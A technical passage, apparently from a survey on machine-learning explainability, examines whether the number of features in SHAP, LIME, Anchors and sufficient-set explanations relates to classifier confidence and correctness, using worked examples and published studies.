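These shares shrink more slowly than the effects of single deletions, because SHAP averages over every order in which the words can be added, and in many of those orders a word is added while the curve is still steep. With a cut-off of 0.05, every word in the table counts and the relation is positive. The relation would still break down for longer documents, since sixteen words would get 0.048 each and none would count. With a cut-off of 0.1, the counts are 3, 5, 0 and 0, the same as for single deletions with a cut-off of 0.05.

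Using logits removes the saturation problem but does not help when features are redundant. Consider a classifier that gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains at least one of the words "excellent", "superb" and "outstanding", and 0.30 otherwise. In a review with only "excellent", deleting that word lowers the probability by 0.65. In a review with all three, deleting any one of them changes neither the probability nor the logit, because the other two remain. A count based on single deletions is therefore 1 for the first review and 0 for the second, although the confidence is the same and the second contains more praise. For the second review, SHAP, with deleted words treated as unknown, gives each word a third of the 0.65, so its count at a cut-off of 0.05 is 3. The sufficient set for that review has one word, and the removal set has three.

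### Longer rules near the decision boundary

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), the successor to LIME, tends by design towards the reversed pattern. It explains a prediction with an if-then rule. A rule's *precision* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when everything outside the rule varies at random. A rule is an *anchor* if the input satisfies it and its precision reaches a required level, which the paper sets to 0.95. An anchor is thus close to the sufficient set at level $\delta$ from the previous section. Among anchors, the method favours the one with the greatest *coverage*, which is the share of the varied inputs the rule applies to. Short rules usually have greater coverage.

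Ribeiro and colleagues write that anchors may be longer for hard predictions, particularly those near the decision boundary. Their example is a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It predicts, with a probability of 0.57, that one married man, a high-school graduate in a blue-collar job, earns more than that. Almost any change to his data would reverse the prediction, so the anchor includes nine of his twelve recorded characteristics, among them his country, race, age range and occupation. Ribeiro and colleagues list such anchors as a limitation of the method because they apply to few other people and reveal little except that the case is close to the boundary.

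In a loan classifier, by contrast, a credit score of 649 or less is enough on its own for the prediction "bad loan". For scores between 649 and 699, the rule for "good loan" also requires the loan amount to fall within a certain range. In a system that answers questions about a picture, the word "What" alone is enough to produce the answer "dog" to many questions, including nonsensical ones. Ribeiro and colleagues present this one-word rule as a sign of behaviour that people would not expect.

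These are individual cases, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not report a correlation between confidence and rule length. They also expect long rules for predictions of very rare classes, and such predictions need not be close to the decision boundary. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, a 2023 astronomy application, also warns that anchors can become quite complex, or cover very little, close to the boundary.

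Lopardo and colleagues analysed the standard software for texts, which looks for the shortest rule with the required precision. They proved that its random variation amounts to keeping or removing each word outside the rule with equal probability. In the four documents, the prediction stays the same as long as at least three words remain. The rule for the three-word document must therefore contain all three. In the five-word document, a two-word rule would need at least one of the other three words to remain, which has a probability of 0.875. This is too low, so the rule again needs three words. In the eight-word document, a two-word rule is enough, with a precision of 0.984. In the twelve-word document, fixing any single word gives a precision of 0.994. The rule lengths are thus 3, 3, 2 and 1, and their correlation with confidence is −0.84.

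Lopardo and colleagues also derive an approximation for linear classifiers in general. For documents like these, with $n$ words of which the rule fixes $a$, it takes the form

$$\text{precision}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{-1.2+0.5\left(a+\frac{n-a}{2}\right)}{0.25\sqrt{n-a}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numerator is the average logit of the varied copies and the denominator is its standard deviation. For the twelve-word document with one fixed word, the average is 2.05 and the standard deviation 0.83, which gives 0.993, very near the exact value. A confident prediction starts so far from the boundary that losing half the words at random rarely takes it across, and the rule has little left to secure.

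*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that anchors usually come from the predicted labels alone. They do not use the logit or the confidence directly, and no sum ties the length of a rule to the logit. The negative relation comes from the tolerance for error. If the required precision in the example were 1 instead of 0.95, every rule would need three words and the relation would disappear.

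Repetition can shorten a rule as well. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". The natural rule lists both words. But if "very" occurs five times, the probability that at least one occurrence remains after the coin flips is $1-2^{-5}$, or 0.969. This is above 0.95, so the rule no longer has to include the word. With four occurrences the probability is 0.938, and the word stays in the rule. In 100 runs of the software, "very" mostly disappeared from the explanation once the text contained a fifth occurrence, although a positive label still requires the word.

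For very confident predictions, the choice of words can also become arbitrary. Any one of the twelve words in the longest document would serve as a rule, and the software picks among such candidates more or less at random. Using a logistic regression trained on Yelp reviews, Lopardo and colleagues compared each rule with an equally long list of the words that had the strongest positive influence on the classifier. They measured the overlap with the same score used to measure stability. The average overlap was 0.80 for positive predictions with a confidence below 0.75, but only 0.35 for all positive predictions. Restaurant and film reviews showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

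### Counting the same evidence more than once

So far the words have been separate pieces of evidence by assumption. Step 3 of the argument makes that assumption about real features, and naive Bayes makes it about every feature it uses. Within each class, naive Bayes treats the features as independent, which reduces the log odds to

$$\log\frac{P(h\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(h'\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\log\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid h)}{P(e_i\mid h')}$$

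This looks like the weight of evidence that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use, except that no term is conditioned on the evidence before it.

If two classes are equally common and a cue is three times as likely in one as in the other, seeing the cue gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. If the cue always comes with exact copies of itself, the copies add no information, because once the first cue is present they are certain in both classes. Naive Bayes still multiplies the odds by 3 for each copy.

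| Cues in the input | Confidence of naive Bayes | Right answer if the cues are independent | Right answer if they are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.75 |

Across many inputs with five copies, the predicted class would be right in 75% of cases, but the classifier assigns it a probability of 99.6% each time. An additive explanation lists five features, each with an attribution of 1.10 on the logit scale. This list is faithful because the classifier adds up exactly these numbers, but it would be the same if the cues were independent. The feature count and the confidence rise together in both cases, so nobody could tell from them whether the cues are copies or independent.

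Partial dependence has a milder effect. Suppose the cue occurs in 60% of inputs in one class and 20% in the other. A second cue copies the first half the time and otherwise occurs independently at the same rates. When the first cue is present, the probability that the second is also present is 0.8 in one class and 0.6 in the other. The second cue should therefore multiply the odds by 4/3, for a final probability of 0.80. Naive Bayes multiplies them by 3 instead, which gives 0.90.

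Such dependence is common in language. *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003) describes a classifier that separates documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" rarely occur apart, but the classifier adds a weight for each, so one mention of San Francisco counts twice as much as one mention of Boston. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times has five units of evidence for Boston and six for San Francisco, so the classifier assigns it to San Francisco. In this case, double counting changes the predicted class as well as the confidence.

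The distortion can be very large. Rennie and colleagues looked for the best constant to add to the log odds when identifying stories about barley in a collection of Reuters news stories. The share of barley stories in the training data implied a constant of −5.43, or odds of about 230 to 1 against. In the most extreme setting they tried, the classifier did best with −94.6, or odds of roughly $10^{41}$ to 1 against. They think the independence assumption probably caused this by giving the barley class far too much weight.

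Repeated words cause a similar problem. The usual version of naive Bayes for text treats each occurrence of a word as an independent draw. Rennie and colleagues calculated that, under this model, the probability of an average word occurring nine times in a document is about $10^{-21}$, whereas the observed frequency was about $10^{-4}$. A word that has occurred once is much more likely to occur again, so later occurrences provide less evidence than the first. Rennie and colleagues suggest replacing the number of occurrences $f$ with $\log(1+f)$, so that nine occurrences count about 3.3 times as much as one.

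In *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, Bennett presents evidence that naive Bayes probabilities approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer. This happens because the classifier sums the words' contributions to the log odds. If each word adds a similar amount, the remaining doubt shrinks by a similar factor with every word, as it does in the table from 0.25 to 0.036 and 0.004. Bennett accepts that new information should change the estimates exponentially, but objects that new words do not always bring new information, so the estimates move toward 0 or 1 too quickly.

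This often leaves the predicted class unchanged. In the example with copies, 0.75 and 0.996 lead to the same decision. *Improved Naive Bayes for Extremely Skewed Misclassification Costs* describes naive Bayes as often surprisingly accurate at choosing the class but poor at assessing the confidence of its decisions. Good accuracy on test data therefore does not guarantee that the confidence added by an extra feature in the explanation was justified.

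Logistic regression avoids this mistake because it fits all its weights together. If three cues always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the fit. That sum would be near 1.10, perhaps as three weights of about 0.37, giving the correct confidence of 0.75. The explanation would still list three features for one piece of evidence.

### Input length as a common cause

In the table of four documents, only the length of the input changed. A longer text has more words for an explanation to list and adds more terms to the logit, so length can raise both the count and the confidence. In the simplest case, where every word in the vocabulary has a non-zero weight and the cut-off is zero, the count is the number of distinct words in the text, so its correlation with confidence is just the correlation between length and confidence.

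Even a classifier that has learned nothing can show the pattern. Suppose a coin flip sets each word's weight to +0.5 or −0.5, regardless of the labels, and the bias is zero. Averaged over all possible coin flips, confidence is 0.66 for documents with four different words and 0.77 for documents with sixteen. Confidence rises because the positive and negative weights usually don't cancel exactly, and the size of their sum grows, on average, with the square root of the number of words. Longer documents therefore have both more features and higher confidence, although the predictions are no more accurate than chance.

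Length can also be a good reason for confidence. A twelve-sentence review of a blender usually gives more information than one that reads "Quiet. It works." If the additional words are largely independent evidence, a well-calibrated classifier should be more confident about the longer review. But the feature count rises with length whether or not the added words are informative, so it can't be used to tell whether they are.

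Methods that reduce the influence of document length in text classifiers also change the counts. Kołcz and Yih, in *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, connect naive Bayes with logarithmic opinion pooling, a rule for combining the judgements of several experts, and use it to derive a way to normalize for document length. In a pool with equal weights, the combined log odds are the average of the experts' log odds instead of their sum. For the cues with a likelihood ratio of 3, averaging gives 0.75 whether there are one, three or five of them, so confidence doesn't rise with the count. This is correct if the cues are copies, but far too low for five independent cues, which should give 0.996.

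A gentler adjustment is common in text classifiers that use TF-IDF, which scores each word by how frequent it is in the document and how rare it is elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the version that scales these scores so that their squares add up to 1. If a document has $n$ different words, all equally rare and each occurring once, every word scores $1/\sqrt n$. If each word also has a weight of 2, four words contribute 1.0 each and 4.0 in total, while sixteen contribute 0.5 each and 8.0 in total. Quadrupling the number of words therefore doubles the total but halves each contribution. If only contributions above 0.6 are counted, the shorter document has four and the longer one has none, even though the classifier is more confident about the longer one.

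Length matters less for tables whose rows all have the same columns and for images divided into the same number of patches. But many tables are mostly zeros, such as a record of which products each customer has bought. In these tables, the number of non-zero entries acts like length, because a customer with more purchases has more features that can add to the logit and that an explanation can list.

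## What has been measured about count, confidence and correctness

Step 1 of the argument is that confidence rises with the feature count across inputs. Most of the published results that look like tests of this claim concern related questions instead. Some researchers ask how many features it takes to guarantee a higher confidence for a single input. Others ask whether the feature count separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The answers can differ. Guaranteeing a higher confidence for an input may take more features even if the count is the same for doubtful and confident predictions. The count may also rise with confidence without separating correct predictions from wrong ones.

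### Count and confidence across inputs

Few researchers have directly measured how the number of features in an explanation relates to the classifier's confidence. The clearest figure is the correlation of .68 that Ramon and colleagues found for neuroticism. They used removal counts, so the arithmetic alone makes a positive correlation likely. But the correlation leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, presumably in part because some predictions rested on a few strong features and others on many weak ones.

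Comparable figures are hard to find for the number of attributions above a cut-off, the effective number of features, or the size of sufficient sets. Anyone who has explained a few hundred predictions could produce them with little extra work, since they already have a confidence and a count for each prediction. However, a study based on SHAP would need several runs per input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that, for several kinds of classifier on one credit dataset, feature rankings could vary more between runs for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

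### More confidence for a single input

A sufficient set normally guarantees the predicted class but not the confidence. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measured how weak this guarantee is and how many features it takes to strengthen it. They worked with boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the outputs of many small decision trees to get a logit $S(x)$. For an explanation $E$ of an input that the classifier labels positive, they define the *minimum confidence threshold* as

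$$\mathrm{MCT}(E)=\min_{x'\supseteq E}S(x')$$

The minimum covers every possible input $x'$ that shares the feature values listed in $E$, however unlikely its other values are. For a negative prediction, the definition uses the maximum instead. In both cases, the result is the logit closest to the decision boundary among those consistent with the explanation.

In one example, two small trees classify irises by their flower measurements. If an explanation lists only the petal width, the logit can be −5 or −3, depending on the petal length. The threshold is therefore −3, so every flower with this petal width is labeled "Setosa" with at least 95.3% confidence.

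Chagas and colleagues build explanations with a stronger guarantee by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn. A solver finds the worst logit that the remaining features allow, and they drop the feature only if that logit is still at least as far from the boundary as the user requires. An ordinary sufficient set is the special case in which the user requires only that the logit stay on the same side of the boundary. The procedure guarantees that no feature in the result is superfluous, but dropping features in a different order may produce a different set.

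Chagas and colleagues explained 100 predictions from each class in four public datasets. They required each explanation to guarantee 25%, 50% or 75% of the input's logit. The table gives the average number of features. The confidence figures are for the predicted class.

| Dataset (number of features) | Predicted class | Average confidence | Class only | 25% of logit | 50% of logit | 75% of logit |
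|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | −1 | 0.84 | 6.48 | 6.94 | 7.68 | 8.38 |
| MAGIC (10) | +1 | 0.84 | 3.52 | 4.03 | 4.38 | 5.29 |
| Adult (14) | −1 | 0.77 | 7.35 | 7.97 | 8.89 | 9.89 |
| Adult (14) | +1 | 0.87 | 4.86 | 5.06 | 5.60 | 6.69 |
| Mushroom (22) | −1 | 0.99 | 3.21 | 3.64 | 4.01 | 6.13 |
| Mushroom (22) | +1 | 0.99 | 3.30 | 4.65 | 6.03 | 8.03 |
| Spambase (57) | −1 | 0.94 | 12.45 | 14.78 | 16.74 | 18.47 |
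| Spambase (57) | +1 | 0.92 | 13.25 | 15.15 | 17.45 | 19.12 |

The strictest confidence requirement lengthened the average explanation by between 29% (negative predictions in MAGIC) and 143% (positive predictions in Mushroom). Chagas and colleagues measure this growth as a share of all the features in the dataset and call it modest. For positive predictions in Spambase, the average explanation gained 5.87 features, which is about 10% of the 57 available but 44% of the explanation's original length.

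The extra features guarantee much higher confidence. The ordinary explanations for those Spambase predictions guaranteed an average confidence of only 0.52, although the predictions had an average confidence of 0.92. Under the strictest requirement, the guarantee rose to 0.89.

This growth follows from the definition. A set of features that guarantees a logit of 2 also guarantees a logit of 1, so the smallest set that guarantees 2 can't have fewer features than the smallest set that guarantees 1. We can't infer from this whether confident predictions have larger sets than doubtful ones. The invented classifier from the previous section, in which every word has a weight of 0.5 and the bias is −1.2, shows the difference. The table gives the size of the smallest sufficient set for different required logits. A dash means that even the whole document doesn't reach the required logit.

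| Words in document | Confidence | Class only | Confidence of 0.75 | Confidence of 0.90 | 50% of the document's own logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.574 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 5 | 0.786 | 3 | 5 | – | 4 |
| 8 | 0.943 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 12 | 0.992 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For the eight-word document, the set grows from three words to five and then seven as the required confidence rises. At any fixed required confidence, the sets for the eight-word and twelve-word documents are the same size, so the more confident prediction does not have the larger set.

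The last column does rise with confidence, because half of the document's own logit is a larger requirement when the prediction is more confident. Chagas and colleagues set their requirements this way, so the lengths of their stricter explanations could correlate positively with confidence because of the experiment's design.

The ordinary explanations don't have this problem, and their averages offer some loose evidence about step 1. In MAGIC, positive and negative predictions had the same average confidence, 0.84, but the negative ones needed nearly twice as many features. In Adult, the positive predictions were more confident and had shorter explanations. In Mushroom and Spambase, the two classes differed little in confidence or explanation length. These class averages could hide a relation within each class, but they show no general tendency for more confident groups of predictions to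 need more features. Chagas and colleagues had the confidence and explanation length for each of the 800 inputs but do not report a correlation.

Even for a single input, the number of features in an explanation doesn't determine how much confidence it guarantees. Chagas and colleagues looked for explanations with the same number of features as the original but a stronger guarantee. They found one for 34% of the negative predictions in MAGIC and 34% of the positive ones in Spambase, but for only 1% of the positive ones in Mushroom. A stronger guarantee can also require different features. For one person in the Adult census data, an explanation with five features, including age and occupation, guaranteed a confidence of 0.51. One with six features guaranteed 0.89 without using either age or occupation.

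### Removal sets for correct and wrong predictions

Martens and Provost provide figures on the separate question of whether the count predicts correctness, using their classifier of web pages with adult content. Their data set had 25,706 pages and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They trained a linear model on 90% of the pages and tested it on the rest, and it classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly. They then searched for removal sets of up to 30 words.

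| | Pages with a removal set of up to 30 words | Average size of the smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (correctly classified as adult) | 76.0% | 15.3 words |
| False positives (wrongly classified as adult) | 90.3% | 9.2 words |

On average, it took more deletions to change a correct prediction than a wrong one, which is consistent with the argument.

Because of the 30-word limit, the averages leave out every page that needed more deletions, which complicates the comparison. For linear models, the first set the search finds is a smallest one, so a page with no removal set within the limit must have needed more than 30 deletions. This was true of 24.0% of the true positives but only 9.7% of the false positives. If each of these pages had needed exactly 31 deletions, the averages would have been 19.1 and 11.3 words. Martens and Provost mention that explanations in this study went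 up to about 50 words. If the missing sets all had between 31 and 50 words, the true difference between the averages was between 5.9 and 12.3 words, compared with the 6.1 in the table. The limit therefore probably hides part of the difference and is unlikely to have created it.

Distance from the decision boundary is a more serious problem. A removal count measures that distance in words, and a reasonably accurate classifier makes most of its mistakes close to the boundary, so false positives would need fewer deletions because they started with lower scores. If the deleted words were equally strong in both groups, true positives would need to start about 1.7 times as far from the boundary as false positives to produce averages of 15.3 deletions for true positives and 9.2 for false positives. That is plausible, but Martens and Provost do not report average scores for the two groups.

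Martens and Provost print the starting score and at least one removal set for ten pages that the classifier labelled adult. Six count as false positives, but they think three of the six do contain adult content and that the human label is wrong.

| Pages | Starting scores | Words in the smallest printed removal set |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as adult | 0.23, 0.89, 0.80, 1.05 | 7, 4, 8, 6 |
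| Labelled non-adult, apparently by mistake | 1.50, 0.81, 0.64 | 35, 24, 15 |
| Really misclassified | 0.47, 0.41, 0.12 | 7, 8, 2 |

(The 15 is the number of steps in the search, which should equal the number of words, but the printed list has only 12.)

Across the ten pages, the correlation between score and number of words in the explanation is 0.68, but it drops to about 0.3 without the page whose explanation has 35 words. Deleting a word lowered the score by an average of 0.03 on one page and 0.23 on another. Martens and Provost describe a similar contrast among other pages. The page with the highest starting score needed about 15 deletions, while the page with the largest removal set needed about 40 despite starting closer to the boundary. The number of deletions therefore depends on both the distance from the boundary and how the evidence is spread over the words.

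The ten pages are examples chosen for publication, so they can't show how much of the difference between 15.3 and 9.2 is due to distance. Comparing correct and wrong predictions with similar starting scores would be a better test.

The three apparently mislabelled pages have much larger removal sets than the three that the classifier really got wrong. If the same is true of the other false positives, correcting the labels would widen the gap between the groups. There are also only about 50 false positives. The test set has about 2,570 pages, so an accuracy of 96.2% means roughly 98 errors, and Martens and Provost count 46 false negatives. They give no margin of error for the averages.

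Their second study used newsgroup posts in seven broad categories and a limit of 10 words. It gives the average removal set size and accuracy for each category, but doesn't compare correct and wrong predictions. The linear classifiers for recreation and society were the most accurate, at 94.2%, with average sets of 2.4 and 1.8 words. The least accurate classifier, at 81.5%, had an average set of 2.7 words. The classifiers were therefore not generally more accurate in categories with larger removal sets.

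### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, also found larger sets for correct predictions, but they studied images and used sufficient sets. Their *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set of pixels $S$ for which

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of the class that the network predicted for the whole image, $x_S$ is the image with every pixel outside $S$ set to the average value, and $\tau$ is a required confidence. To find such a set, Carter and colleagues mask one pixel at a time, each time choosing the one whose masking lowers the confidence least. Once every pixel is masked, they restore pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches $\tau$. The restored pixels are the sufficient set.

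Most of the tests used three neural networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds. At a required confidence of 0.99, the average sufficient set contained between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

Carter and colleagues also gave the networks only the last 5% of pixels to survive the masking. ResNet20 classified 92.48% of these reduced test images correctly, compared with 92.52% of the full ones. All three networks were, on average, slightly more confident about the reduced images. With a random 5% of the pixels, accuracy fell to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

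Four participants classified 100 of the same images and were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Human accuracy on the full images is about 94%. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* for a network finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing people would recognize as relevant.

The researchers found the same in ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, using a network called Inception v3. The full search would have taken about four billion runs of the network for each sufficient set, so they used an approximation that masks 100 pixels at a time. On average, 9.1% of an image was enough for a confidence of at least 0.90. Many of the selected pixels lay outside the object. In a picture of a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

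Carter and colleagues argue that the small subsets contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained only on the 5% subsets reached almost the usual accuracy on the subsets of the test images. But the pixels were chosen using the whole image, to preserve the first network's prediction, so their positions may themselves reveal the class. Consistent with this, ResNet20, which normally reaches 92.5% accuracy, reached 94.9% when trained and tested on subsets chosen by ResNet18, matching ResNet18's own accuracy. The finding that the original networks were highly confident on the subsets does not depend on this experiment.

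### Can lower confidence explain the smaller sets?

Carter and colleagues found that correctly classified images had larger sufficient sets on average than wrongly classified ones at every required confidence they tested. This was true for CIFAR-10 and for a random sample of 2,000 images from CIFAR-10-C, a version with added blur, noise and other damage. They do not report the comparison for ImageNet.

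Carter and colleagues argue that low confidence can't explain this difference, unlike the one for web pages. The networks were less confident about the images they got wrong. That should have made the sufficient sets for those images larger, because fewer pixels can be removed before confidence falls below the required level, but the sets were smaller.

The argument correctly rules out one explanation, that lower confidence directly makes the sets smaller. But it relies on the assumption that confidence in the whole image largely determines the size of the set, which need not be true. In an invented example with two images, a classifier adds up evidence from separate patches and needs a logit of 4.6 to reach a confidence of 0.99.

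| | Evidence for the predicted class | Evidence against | Logit | Confidence | Patches needed for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | ten patches of +1 | none | 10 | 0.99995 | 5 |
| Image 2 | three patches of +3 | one patch of −4 | 5 | 0.993 | 2 |

Image 2 has the lower confidence and the smaller set because a few strong patches favour the predicted class and another patch opposes it. A wrongly classified photograph could easily be like this, with one misleading detail that outweighs the contrary evidence from the rest of the picture. Masking can remove the contrary evidence early, which would also explain why the real networks were more confident about 5% of an image than about all of it.

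The selection of images also weakens the argument. For each required confidence, Carter and colleagues used only images that the network had originally classified with at least that confidence. At 0.99, the confidences in both groups therefore lie between 0.99 and 1, so their averages differ by less than 0.01. The logits could still differ considerably, but Carter and colleagues compare average confidence.

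Differences between classes are another possible explanation. Carter and colleagues note that set size varies significantly with the predicted class. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 images to each of two classes. In one, every set has 30 pixels and 2% of the predictions are wrong. In the other, every set has 15 pixels and 10% are wrong. Sets for correct predictions then average 22.8 pixels, 30% more than the 17.5 for wrong ones, even though size is unrelated to correctness within either class. Comparing sets within each predicted class would rule out this explanation, but Carter and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

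Calibration also changes the explanation sizes. Carter and colleagues recalibrated one network of each type with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same constant. This leaves every predicted class unchanged but lowers the confidence of an overconfident network. If the constant is 1.5, for example, a two-class network needs an original logit of 6.9 instead of 4.6 to reach a confidence of 0.99.

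After recalibration, the average sufficient set at 0.99 grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached a confidence of 0.99, down from 9,048. The size of a set at 0.99 therefore depends partly on how the network's confidence is scaled. Carter and colleagues avoid comparing set sizes across networks for this reason. They do not report whether correct predictions still had larger sets after recalibration.

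Correct predictions had larger sufficient sets, and lower confidence does not by itself explain why. But it is unclear whether a larger set itself indicates correctness or is a by-product of the class and the distribution of the evidence.

Two ways of enlarging the sets had different effects on accuracy. Combining five ResNet18 networks into one classifier enlarged the sets and raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1%. Training and testing a ResNet18 with a random fifth of the pixels missing also enlarged the sets, but accuracy fell to 94.2% on ordinary images while rising from 75.1% to 80.4% on the damaged ones.

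### Later results for image classifiers

Carter and colleagues studied networks with designs from the mid-2010s, apart from one vision transformer, a newer type that gave similarly puzzling pixel sets in their examples. A later study of several image classifiers, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), found the opposite relation between size and correctness. Minimal pixel sets for the ImageNet validation images were larger for wrong classifications, by an average of 2.6%. For CalTech-256, another collection of photographs, the difference was 3.3%.

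The classifiers differed in accuracy by as much as 10%, and one with many errors and generally large sets could have distorted a simple comparison. The study therefore used a statistical model that allows for differences between classifiers. Both results were statistically significant, but according to the paper, effects of this size may have little practical importance. The paper also describes cases in which two classifiers used sets of similar size and position in the same image but assigned the image to different classes.

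This shows that larger sufficient sets do not reliably indicate correct predictions, though it does not repeat the experiment by Carter and colleagues, who made their comparison on different and much smaller images. Kawano and colleagues found a positive relation in images, but they counted the separate regions that are each sufficient, and an image can have many such regions that are all small.

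*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used the size of an explanation to detect errors. It tested how well size separates 500 correct predictions from 500 wrong ones on each of two datasets, handwritten digits and traffic signs. The measure was the area under the ROC curve. For a score that should be higher for wrong predictions, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Size was competitive with confidence, the usual basis for detecting errors.

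This is some of the best evidence that the size of an explanation is informative about whether a prediction is correct. But it does not support the idea that more features are better, because a detector works equally well whether correct or incorrect predictions have the larger explanations. It also does not establish how much size would improve error detection if confidence were already used, since two measures can detect errors about equally well because they contain much the same information.

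The equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions make the task look easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a cut-off on size flags 80% of wrong predictions and 20% of correct ones. In the balanced sample, 80% of the flagged predictions are wrong. If the classifier is wrong on only 2% of its inputs, about 8% of the flagged predictions are wrong.

### Language models

Measurements for classifiers built on large language models are even scarcer. A study would need to count the features behind each prediction, using one of the rules above, and compare the counts with confidence or correctness, but the closest results do not make this comparison.

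Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how many dimensions of a language model's internal activations are needed to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, they reduced the activations to a few directions chosen for their relation to correctness and tested how well a simple classifier could separate the answers. Performance was best with 2 to 8 dimensions and then declined. For GPT-2, the smallest model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32.

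Cho and colleagues chose these dimensions once for a whole dataset, so the number of dimensions is the same for every question and can't vary with the confidence of an answer. It is therefore not a feature count in the sense of step 1. The decline shows only that, with limited labelled examples, extra dimensions mostly added noise to the classifier that judged the answers.

Models that answer questions about pictures can be highly confident while barely using the relevant evidence. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three such models, including one from the Qwen3-VL series, all gave a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.99. In some cases the models denied that a visible object was there, and in others they misread a colour. Removing the relevant part of the picture barely affected the answers, so a count of the relevant regions that influenced these predictions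 would be close to zero. The six cases are hand-picked, so they do not show how common such errors are.

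## Whether the explanation reports the right features

A count taken from a LIME or SHAP explanation is informative about the classifier only if step 2 holds, meaning that the explanation reports the features the classifier used. Removal sets are less prone to this problem because anyone can check one by deleting its features and rerunning the classifier. LIME and SHAP estimate attributions from many altered inputs, so they can produce a plausible count that does not match what the classifier does.

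### A linear model that fits badly

LIME's attributions are the coefficients of a linear model, but few classifiers are linear. Two invented cases show how the consequences depend on the way a classifier is nonlinear.

The first is the earlier classifier, in which any one of "excellent", "superb" and "outstanding" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.30 to 0.95. There are eight ways to keep or delete the three words in a review that has all of them. If LIME weights all eight equally, the coefficient of each word is 0.16 and the intercept is 0.63. For the full review, the linear model then predicts a probability of 1.11, which is impossible. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's output that it reproduces, is only 0.43. Yet the explanation lists the right three words and correctly shows them as equally important.

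In the second case, the classifier has learned how "not" and "bad" interact. A review that contains both words or neither gets a 0.9 probability of being positive, and a review that contains exactly one gets 0.1. For the review "Not bad", the linear model that best fits the four possible versions gives both words a coefficient of zero. The explanation therefore has a feature count of zero, although deleting either word reverses the prediction. Exact SHAP values are also zero for both words, because adding either word first lowers the probability by 0.8, adding it second raises it by 0.8, and SHAP averages the two.

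The $R^2$ in the second case is 0, so the user at least has a reason to distrust the explanation. A value of 0.3 or 0.4 is harder to interpret, because the list of features may still be right.

### Stable lists from a poor fit

Almohammadi, Bilal and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this kind in *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection*. They trained a classifier to detect attacks on healthcare networks, using 16,318 records from a laboratory testbed with medical sensors. Each record combines measurements of network traffic with a patient's vital signs. The classifier averages the logits of boosted trees trained at five simulated sites.

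The researchers explained 100 test records, half of which the classifier had labelled as attacks. They ran LIME five times on each record, with 5,000 altered copies per run.

| Measure for LIME | Average |
|---|---|
| Overlap between the top three features of different runs | 0.972 |
| $R^2$ of the linear model | 0.332 |
| Gap between the linear model's prediction and the classifier's probability | 0.351 |

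The first figure shows that the lists were repeatable. Two lists of three features that differ have an overlap of at most 0.5, so an average of 0.972 means that at least 94% of the pairs of runs listed the same three features. It doesn't show that they listed the right features, because with 5,000 copies LIME can find nearly the same linear model every time, and that model can still describe the classifier badly.

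The linear models reproduced a third of the variation in the classifier's output, and each was far off even for the record it was meant to explain. If the classifier gave an attack a probability of 0.95, an error of 0.35 would put the linear model's estimate at 0.60 or 1.30. The coefficient sizes are therefore unreliable, and every count based on attributions depends on them.

Almohammadi and colleagues tested whether the listed features matter to the classifier by replacing each one with its median value in the training data. The table shows the average drop in the probability of the predicted class, alongside the average drop when separately drawn random features were replaced.

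| Features replaced | LIME's top features | Random features | SHAP's top features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.097 | 0.383 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.191 | 0.445 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.461 | 0.263 | 0.459 | 0.284 |

Replacing LIME's top feature lowered the probability by about 0.38, compared with about 0.09 for a random feature. This is good evidence that LIME usually put an important feature first, despite the poor fit. Replacing the top feature from SHAP, which the researchers could compute exactly for these trees, had almost the same effect. The top three features from SHAP and LIME overlapped by 0.92 on average.

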